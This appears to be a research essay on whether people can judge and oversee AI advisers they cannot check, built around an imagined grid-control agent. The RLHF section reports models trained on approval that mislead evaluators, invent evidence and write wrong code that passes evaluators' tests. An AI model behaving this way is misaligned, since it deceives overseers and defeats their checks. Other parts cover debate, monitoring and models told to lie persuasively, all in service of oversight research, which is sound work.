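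In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different levels of real experience in a complex task to predict how long novices would need for it. The most experienced people made the worst predictions, underestimating the time, while people with intermediate experience came closer. The experts kept underestimating even after Hinds tried to correct them, for example by making them aware of surprises that could delay a novice. If the same holds for grid operators, a trainee with one year in the control room might judge better than the chief engineer whether the manager will follow a message.

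### Novices taught by experts and by beginners

A wrong prediction matters only if it makes the explanation worse. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) tested this in *Bothered by abstraction* with an electronic circuit-wiring task. In their first study, experts and beginners gave novices instructions for the task. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones.

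In the second study by Hinds and colleagues, novices taught by beginners performed better on the task they had been taught than novices taught by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But when the novices then tried a different task in the same domain, those taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues think the experts' abstract concepts helped the novices apply what they had learned to the new task.

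Two messages the duty manager might receive show what is at stake. Both are our own.

| | Message | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the style of a beginner | The generator near the hospital is at its limit. If one more line fails, the city could go dark. Cutting this district for twenty minutes takes the strain off. | Make sense of tonight's request |
| In the style of an expert | The area is short of reactive power, which has to come from nearby, so a normal voltage reading can hide a thin margin. | Recognise the same danger next month, in another district, with a different cause |

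The first message is probably better if the manager has two minutes and will never see such a request again. But a manager who learns only to approve cuts when a generator is at its limit will also do so when the cut is a mistake. The approval step protects people mostly on unusual evenings, which resemble the second task more than the first. The experts' way of explaining may therefore be more useful to an overseer than their pupils' results on the first task suggest.

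The novices' complaints were also a poor measure of how much they had learned. Novices taught by experts reported more problems with the instructions but did better on the new task. If a company revised its agent's messages until managers stopped complaining, it could remove the concepts that would have helped the managers later.

The experiment varied the instructor but not the wording. Experts and beginners differ in other ways too, so abstraction may not be the whole cause. The experiment also doesn't show that an explainer has to choose between the concrete and the abstract. An agent could state the concrete danger first, then add the general principle or save it for a less urgent time.

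### Whether the explainer notices confusion

An explainer who starts in the wrong place could still recover by watching the listener and going back a step when they look lost. One-to-one tutoring gives the explainer the best chance to do this. Jeong, Siler and Chi studied how well tutors do it in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (1997), and later re-examined recorded biology lessons. The tutors could judge roughly how much of the correct account a student had taken in, though they tended to overestimate it. They were very poor at detecting the student's mistaken beliefs.

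This is a serious weakness for an agent that explains voltage collapse. Suppose the manager accepts that reactive power must come from nearby, but still believes that a collapse begins with a visibly low voltage. That false belief makes them refuse the cut at 96%. If the agent checks only whether the manager has absorbed the correct points, it will find that they have absorbed one and miss the false belief.

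Tutors often ask students whether they understand. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analyzed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and found that the replies to such questions were very misleading. The quality of a student's answers to the tutor's other questions was the most reliable indicator of understanding, while the quality of the student's own questions was only a marginal one. An agent that asks its manager "Is that clear?" and receives a yes has therefore learned very little about whether the manager understood. It also learns little when the manager asks no questions or asks a clumsy one.

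Professional experience helps with part of the task. When 21 teachers and 25 students tutored people about the human circulatory system, the teachers judged more accurately than the students whether a person knew a lot or a little, and how many of the relevant concepts the person would know.

*Learning from human tutoring*, by Chi, Siler and colleagues, describes tutoring as a very effective form of instruction and tests three explanations of why: the tutor's moves, the student's own construction of knowledge, and the interaction between them. If students construct much of the knowledge themselves, tutoring can work even when the tutor misjudges them. A student with an hour can repair a bad explanation by thinking it through, but a duty manager with a few minutes and a blackout approaching mostly can't.

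### Which feedback corrects which failing

Explanations fail in these studies when the explainer can't imagine not knowing something, packs several steps into one abstract phrase, or thinks a confused listener has understood. Each problem needs a different kind of feedback, and researchers have tested some remedies more thoroughly than others.

Telling explainers about a listener's ignorance does little to help them imagine it. Warning them failed, and so did giving them the correct answer after each guess in the Chicago experiment. Trading helped, but it removed only half the bias. Testing the message on people like the listener is more promising than relying on the explainer's judgement. The grid company could show a draft message to 20 administrators who resemble the duty manager, giving some a description of an evening when the cut is right and others a description of one when it is wrong,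 and count how many judge the cut correctly. If only 11 do, the message is barely better than chance.

That count doesn't show which step is missing, so someone has to watch a novice use the explanation and note where they stop or go wrong. If several administrators ask why the region can't borrow power from its neighbour, the writer has left out that reactive power doesn't travel far. People who learned the subject recently may also notice such gaps, as the success of the beginner instructors suggests. The writer should add the missing step but keep the concept, as the results on the second task show.

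An explainer who misreads the listener needs to ask a question whose answer depends on whether the listener has understood. For example, the agent could ask, "The screen shows 96%. Could the grid still be close to collapse?" A manager with the common false belief will say no. Schulman proposed a similar quiz to decide whether the manager may approve, but here the agent also uses the answers to correct its explanation. Whoever writes the question must already know which false beliefs are common, and tutors are bad at guessing them. Records of earlier managers' mistakes would be a better source.

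### Whether language models share the failing

Several studies suggest that language models misjudge what people find hard. This can't be because they have forgotten what they found hard as novices, since they never were novices.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions whose real difficulty had been measured in field tests with students. The questions came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (667 questions), Cambridge tests of English reading (793), and the SAT, an American college admission test (1,338 in reading and writing, 1,385 in mathematics). The models saw each question's text and correct answer.

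Li and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking of the questions with the students' ranking. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | All models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| English reading | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
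| SAT reading and writing | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

More capable models didn't reliably make better estimates. GPT-5 did best on the medical questions, but on SAT mathematics it did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. The advanced models also rated most questions as fairly easy, and so overestimated the students. They agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so a second model's opinion on whether the manager will understand may add little.

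Li and colleagues also treated the models as a class of students and used their mistakes to rank the questions by difficulty. This ranking matched the human one even less well than the models' explicit estimates did, because many questions that people find hard are trivial for the models. An agent that assumes its manager finds the same things difficult as it does would therefore do worse than one that tries to estimate the manager's difficulties directly.

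Li and colleagues also told the models to imagine being a weak, average or strong student. A model told to be a weak student kept giving the right answers, and The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, a news report on the work, notes that the role changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The report concludes that the method didn't work, which is fair as a description of the role-play. But averaging each model's difficulty estimates over the different roles raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. According to The Decoder, combining the 14 best models raised it to about 0.66. So the models hold some information about human difficulty that they don't give when asked directly once.

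These correlations compare models with students' results, not with teachers' guesses, so they don't show that a model judges students worse than a human expert would. The newest model compared was GPT-5, and later ones may do better.

The difficulty of an exam question describes a whole population, but an agent usually has to judge one person at one moment. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) came closer to that situation by asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that a student would get the next step of a chemistry problem right. They used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved the problems, 630 steps in all.

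The students got about 36% of the steps right. GPT-4.1 predicted 69% on average when it saw only the student's last remark, and 83% when it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring program's feedback. The additional context made it only slightly better at distinguishing steps the student got right from steps they got wrong. In pairs with one step of each kind, the model gave the higher probability to the right one 53% of the time with little context and 57% with more, where guessing would give 50%.

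The form of the question also affected the predictions. When Borchers and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no and gave little context, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 42% of steps, which is close to the true rate. But its predictions were correct for only 54% of steps, while always predicting failure would have been correct for 64%. WizardLM-2-7B, a smaller open model, also overestimated the students, though the extra context reduced its error when it answered yes or no.

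GPT-4.1 was also asked to continue students' thinking as a novice would. When one student said only "Two atoms", it produced an orderly solution to the whole problem. Borchers and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn from experts' polished solutions and have no working-memory limits to interrupt them. The researchers deliberately used minimal instructions, so better prompts or training on real students' remarks might improve the result. For the grid agent, the effect of context is the most worrying finding, because an agent about to ask for a power cut has a great deal of context, much of it about the grid rather than the manager.

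Models can also write explanations that are too hard for their audience. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) tested models on Nepal's school curriculum. Kimi K2 scored 0.95 for correct solutions but 0.78 for clarity, and even the best models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, failed on clarity in about 9% of interactions. The typical faults, much like the human experts', were skipped steps and university vocabulary in answers for ten-year-olds. The clarity score rates only the text and doesn't measure what a child learned from it.

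Some evidence points the other way. Experts often can't say how they do what they do, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can do it for them. It compares a three-step framework, which earlier researchers built from interviews with expert tutors, with guidance that a language model wrote, in some versions after reading conversations between tutors and novices. The same model also used both to reply to novices and graded the replies, so the grades may partly reflect its own preferences. Even if the result holds up, a model that can describe well how good tutors respond to confusion may still fail to notice that a particular manager is confused.

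The most natural way to correct models is to give them data about real listeners. The Decoder mentions training on students' errors as one option. An agent with a record of which messages led managers to right and wrong answers would no longer have to imagine being a manager, which the role-play results suggest it does badly.

### Gaps too wide to teach across

The novices in these experiments lacked knowledge that they could have acquired. A person can learn to wire a circuit, and the informed students in Camerer and colleagues' study knew a single number that the others didn't. The experiments therefore support the claim that explainers underestimate the inferential distance to a listener, but they don't show how that error grows when the distance is a hundred steps instead of seven.

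In the formula, *w* might even fall as the gap in knowledge widens, as long as the explainer can see the gap. An adult explaining electricity to a four-year-old doesn't assume that the child knows what a generator is, because the gap is obvious. The duty manager may be worse off than the child, because a competent adult who uses words such as "voltage" and "load" correctly gives few signs of how much they don't know. To settle this, an experiment would have to vary the size of the gap and its visibility separately. One test of learning from a superior system had chess grandmasters study the moves of a stronger program, but they already had most of the concepts of the game.

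Classroom studies also need someone who knows the right answer to mark the student's work. On the grid, there may be no one who knows for certain whether a cut was needed, so a manager who has misunderstood the explanation can stay confident for years without anyone discovering the mistake.

Even without the curse of knowledge, an agent could not explain every decision. A grid engineer can't retrace 10,000 simulations, however well the agent understands the engineer's mind. An agent with a *w* of 0 would still fail to explain them, but it would expect to fail. It could tell the engineer so before asking for approval, and offer claims the engineer can check instead of an explanation they would only seem to follow.

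## Experiments on judging an adviser whose work one cannot check

An agent that can't explain its reasoning can still say how sure it is, put its case in simple words and answer questions. A second agent could also argue for the opposite decision. Goldman's advice to novices left open how well people use such cues. Experimenters have tested several of these cues with advisers who are wrong at a known rate.

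A cue helps only if it leads people to follow advice more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If people follow an adviser 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the adviser has persuaded them but hasn't helped them tell good advice from bad.

### How sure the adviser sounds

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser gave reasonably accurate probabilities, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

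Feedback can correct the heuristic. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants could revise each guess after hearing from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and they learned the true weight each time. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident and, independently of that, either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants moved 85% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimate and 50% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings.

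In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, charged others a lottery ticket for it, and gave the rest none. The charge was high, since each photograph could earn at most two tickets. The table shows how far people moved towards the adviser's estimate.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
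|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are. Without feedback, the adviser's actual accuracy had no significant effect. When participants could buy feedback, they bought it for about 13% of a confident adviser's photographs and 32% of a hesitant one's. Confident advisers were therefore checked less often, as well as being more persuasive.

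*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation itself is highly certain.

The duty manager rarely learns whether a cut was necessary, so they mostly work without feedback. Relying on the agent's confidence is sensible if the agent is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. But an honest agent can still be overconfident, and the manager would see the same "90%" on the screen. The company would have to check the agent's calibration beforehand, for instance on simulated evenings where the right answer is known.

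### How easy the message is to read

Plain language can make readers more confident in themselves rather than in the adviser. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) compared people who had read science articles written for the public with people who had read articles for experts. After the popular articles, readers trusted their own judgement more and were less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable, which the researchers call the easiness effect. They suggest that a simplified account can give readers the impression that they already have a fairly complete picture, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The evidence is thin because the study had only 73 participants, a weakness that Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth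 era* also pointed out.

If the effect is real, it complicates the case for simple queries. A manager will understand every word of the beginner-style message about the generator near the hospital, and may therefore see no reason to ring the grid engineer. They could then approve a bad cut too quickly, or refuse a good one because 96% voltage looks normal and they feel qualified to judge it.

Making the message harder to read would lead the manager to call the engineer more often, but only because the manager hadn't understood it. It might be better to include a statement of what the summary omits and who could check it, such as "This leaves out the stability calculation, which the duty engineer can repeat in five minutes." Someone would need to test whether managers then call the engineer on the evenings when they should.

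### One adviser or two

AI researchers have studied the similar problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, which they call scalable oversight. They often compare two arrangements. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the judge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about a story they hadn't read. The advisers had read it and could reveal short quotations. In consultancy, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The human advisers were more skilled than the AI ones, and their greater skill raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation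 as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on a similar reading task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because each debater had an opponent that could expose a bad argument.

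Debate has kept its advantage over consultancy in later work. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate led to more accurate verdicts for every type of judge. The human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. The duty manager is in that position too. However, an honest agent doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time, as the consultants in the experiments did, so the 74% is a poor forecast of how often the manager will be right. It is better read as a measure of how well people can tell good advice from bad when they hear only one side.

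### Lacking the text and lacking the knowledge

The judges in the reading experiments could have answered the questions themselves if they had been able to read the story. They lacked facts, which are the easiest thing to supply, and one well-chosen quotation could be enough to decide an answer. Debate suits this situation because each side can quote what the other leaves out.

A gap in ability is different, because two accurate quotations don't help a manager who lacks the concepts to weigh them.

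Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to this by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. Debate again beat consultancy, though they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. They say that strong evidence for debate would be a significant improvement over judges who answer without the article, which they didn't find. Debate helped judges compared with answering alone mainly on reading tasks. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see all the text, such as mathematics.

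*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied human judges who lacked the relevant knowledge. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. The researchers withheld no information, so someone who knew the subjects could have answered the questions.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the answer it defended was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted GPT-4.5's answer in the fifth conversation.

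| Last question | Feedback after each answer | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four consecutive wrong answers made no significant difference to whether people followed the fifth. With feedback, people relied much less on the model that had been wrong. But a model's good record also made people easier to mislead when it then gave a wrong answer. In the third row, two thirds gave up a correct answer, although they had been 95% sure of it on average.

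An overseer who cannot tell when an adviser is wrong can do worse by following it most of the time than by always following it. On the last questions of the three experiments where the AI could be right or wrong, people switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. Suppose the duty manager at first disagrees with the grid agent, switches to its view 80% of the time whether or not it is right, and the agent is right in 90% of these disagreements. The manager then makes the right decision 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), whereas always obeying would give 90%. The manager refuses good and bad proposals at the same rate, and most proposals are good, so most refusals block good ones.

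People who were more confident in their own answer were better at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer had almost no advantage over a false one when the participant was initially 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points at 90%. Nearly all of this improvement came from participants who were initially right. The estimated chance of persuading them of a wrong answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to a still high 60% at 90% confidence.

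Single advisers have become more persuasive since the first debate experiments. In 2023, human advisers were more skilled than AI ones. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people to adopt or keep its answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. The tasks differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable across years. If greater skill still makes a lone adviser's errors harder to spot, as it did in 2023, a manager who hears from only one agent is probably worse off now.

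### Answers trained to win approval

Those advisers defended wrong answers because the experimenters told them to. Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without any such instruction. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of, or that a second program predicts they will approve of.

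Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They could consult the passage, so they were limited mainly by time. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Training barely improved the answers on either task, but it greatly affected how people judged them.

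| Task and source of the training signal | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

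In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This was not from lack of effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The programming result matters for any scheme that relies on checks. The training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators rely on a few simple tests. After training, Wen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators depend even more on their tests. A phone call to the power station is a good check on a grid agent that has never had a reason to prepare for it. But if the company rewards the agent whenever such calls confirm its claims, the agent may learn to propose cuts that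 pass this check even when the cuts are bad.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute whether this was a realistic test. They found that the code for the reading task cut passages to 482 tokens during training. In about 86 to 88% of cases, this removed the information needed to answer. The program that gave the rewards received no passage. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only by making its answers more convincing.

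Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general-preference signal: predicted approval rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward program the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two training set-ups. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

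Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long texts in training. They say they withheld the passage from the reward program on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Both sides accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in ordinary training remains in doubt, and the percentages in the table are a poor guide to it.

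The dispute does not cover the case closest to the grid. In the reruns, the model and the reward program either both had the full passage or neither did. A grid agent trained on managers' approvals would know the state of the grid, but the managers would not. The agent could learn to be right, but its reward would still depend on what the managers find convincing.

None of this requires intent to deceive. In our own example, a proposed cut is right on half of the evenings, and an agent can describe it in two ways, both true.

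| Wording | Approved when the cut is right | Approved when it is wrong | Approval overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 52.5% |

Training on approval favours the second wording even though it leads to worse decisions, whereas rewarding correct decisions would favour the first. The agent need not compare the two or want anything from the manager, because training makes the rewarded wording more common. Similarly, Wen and colleagues report that models they trained on actual correctness gave better answers and misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

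Their approval-trained models also invented evidence, which an honest agent wouldn't do. But the models selected convenient passages and made their arguments more consistent too, as an honest but mistaken agent could. It is harder to say how far true statements alone can mislead. Jones and colleagues found only 51 conversations out of 3,563 that contained misleading but technically true statements and no false ones.

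Detecting bad intentions may not help much either. A method that reads a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified the bad programs written by a model its developers had deliberately corrupted, but a similar method did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their approval-trained model. People also struggle to tell error from deceit. Participants who learned that their adviser had been wrong every time thought it about as likely that the adviser was mistaken as that someone had told it to mislead them.

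### Which cues survive

Stated confidence failed as a cue wherever people had no free feedback, and readable messages seem to reassure people even when they haven't understood enough. Pleasantness is no better as a cue. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the only tactic in an AI's first message that predicted success in changing the participant's mind. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

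Questioning the adviser used to expose some wrong answers. Across all four experiments, AI advisers gave up their position in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where the answer was true. A retreat was therefore rare, but it was almost conclusive evidence that the answer was false. Every retreat came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never retreated in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most retreats. People were also better at telling true answers from false ones when the adviser was human. Human advisers persuaded them of true answers 65% of the time and of false ones 33%, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5.

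In experiments, an adviser's track record helped people judge the advice, provided that they learned promptly whether each piece was right. A track record helps people spot a bad adviser but can make a good adviser's rare mistakes more convincing. Debate between opposing advisers also repeatedly worked better than a single adviser, although the best results come from judges who had not seen a text, rather than judges who could not understand it. Judges' own knowledge gave them some protection too, even against a fluent adviser. The duty manager's own knowledge is more likely to help with the hospital's generator than with the reactive margin.

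## Experiments on AI explanations, including contrastive and selective ones

A good explanation would show the duty manager where their own knowledge matters. One theory of how to write such an explanation starts from what people mean when they ask "why?"

### Why this rather than that

If someone asks why a colleague came to work by train, "because it's quicker than cycling" is a good answer only if they expected the colleague to cycle. If they expected the colleague to drive, a better answer is that the car is at the garage. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) draws on his work and on Tim Miller's long review of social science. According to Miller's review, the explanations people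 ask for and give mostly answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. The foil also shows what the person expected, and so what they might be missing.

A contrastive explanation gives only the differences between the fact and the foil, so it is usually short. A selective explanation gives only the causes judged relevant to this listener. Someone who asks why a house burned down wants to hear about the faulty wiring, not the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. Both kinds leave out true causes, so they can steer the listener.

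Here is a fairly complete version of the grid agent's request, with invented figures:

> A transmission line failed at 18:10, and the generator near the hospital can give no more voltage support. The reactive margin at the main substation is 40 megavars, and the voltage is 96% of nominal. If another line fails, a collapse is likely. A standby generator will start in twenty minutes and remove the danger, though it started late on two of its last ten calls. I simulated 14 remedies. Cutting the hospital district raises the margin to 180 megavars, which is enough to survive the loss of any one line. Cutting half of it raises the margin to 120, which is enough to survive the loss of any line but one. Cutting the harbour district raises it to 55, which is not enough. Cutting the whole hospital district affects 9,000 homes and the hospital.

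A contrastive version is well under half as long:

> Cut power to the hospital district rather than the harbour district, because only a cut near the main substation relieves the shortage there. Cut it now rather than in an hour, because the grid may not survive another line failure in the twenty minutes before the standby generator starts.

The manager can understand all of the second message, which answers two questions they might well ask. The table shows what the message leaves out.

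| Left out | Consequence for the manager |
|---|---|
| The margins in megavars and the number of simulations | None, because the manager can't use them |
| The voltage of 96% | They see it on their screen anyway, and may still think nothing is wrong |
| The option of cutting half the district | They don't know they could ask for it |
| The standby generator's late starts | They can't allow for a longer cut, which matters if the hospital has no backup power |

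### Explanations that make people agree

Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping that a person who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier experiments were badly suited to testing this, because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

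Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. On each task, one group of about 100 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

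On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw an explanation of that answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

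The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these errors obvious and then learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, but the duty manager seldom gets that feedback.

Showing evidence for both sides didn't raise accuracy. In some groups the AI also highlighted the strongest evidence for its second choice, either every time or only when its confidence was below the median. The median was a sensible threshold because seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews fell in the less confident half, so it was wrong in 28% of those cases and 4% of the others. When the AI's confidence was low, seeing evidence for its second choice made people agree with the AI less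 often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

People's opinions of the AI's help were also a poor guide to whether it improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence called its assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The first group's decisions were not significantly better than the second's.

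### Seeing exactly how the model works

Highlighted words give only a rough idea of how a model reached its answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better if they can see the whole calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. For some, the formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For others it used eight, but the predictions were practically the same. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it predicted.

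The experiments included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms alone. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. They did understand the formula, since those who saw the two-feature version were the best at predicting the prices it would give.

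Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from how odd the flat was. Two further experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then did no harm. In the fourth, seeing the formula did harm again, except among participants who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model's price more, whether or not they saw the formula.

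The experiments also give some support to selecting causes. On ordinary flats, people who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than the other groups, although it predicted the same prices as the shorter formula. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the shorter list of features came from a simpler model, not from choosing causes to suit the listener.

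The duty manager might therefore learn more from "This is the first cut we have proposed while the hospital's generator is away" than from a page of simulation results. But to write that warning, the agent has to know what is unusual about the evening. The researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had chosen them to make the formula fail.

### What checking costs

*Over-reliance* means accepting an adviser's recommendation when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats it as a choice rather than carelessness. People weigh the effort of doing the task themselves, or of checking the AI's answer, against what they would gain. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier doesn't change that trade-off, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce over-reliance, which could explain the disappointing results of earlier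 experiments. If an explanation does make checking easier, over-reliance should fall.

A short calculation of our own shows how an explanation can push in either direction. Let *p* be the manager's estimate of the chance that the agent is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm it would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

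Suppose *p* is 10%, *d* is one half, *L* is 100 and *c* is 4. The left side is 5, so the manager checks. The agent then adds a fluent paragraph that halves the manager's estimate of *p* but makes the check no easier. The left side falls to 2.5 and the manager stops checking, although the agent is wrong as often as before. If the paragraph also gave the power station's number and the reading to ask for, *c* might drop to 1, and the manager would check again.

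On this account, highlighting words in a beer review helped little because readers still had to read the whole review to know whether the AI was right. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, as is a claim the manager can settle by phone, but no explanation makes 14 simulations easy to check.

People may treat an easy check as proof of more than it tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who work with AI coding agents and had trouble reviewing the agents' code. Some took passing test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Similarly, a manager who has confirmed the generator's limit may feel that they have also confirmed the need for a cut.

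### Contrasts built around a likely mistake

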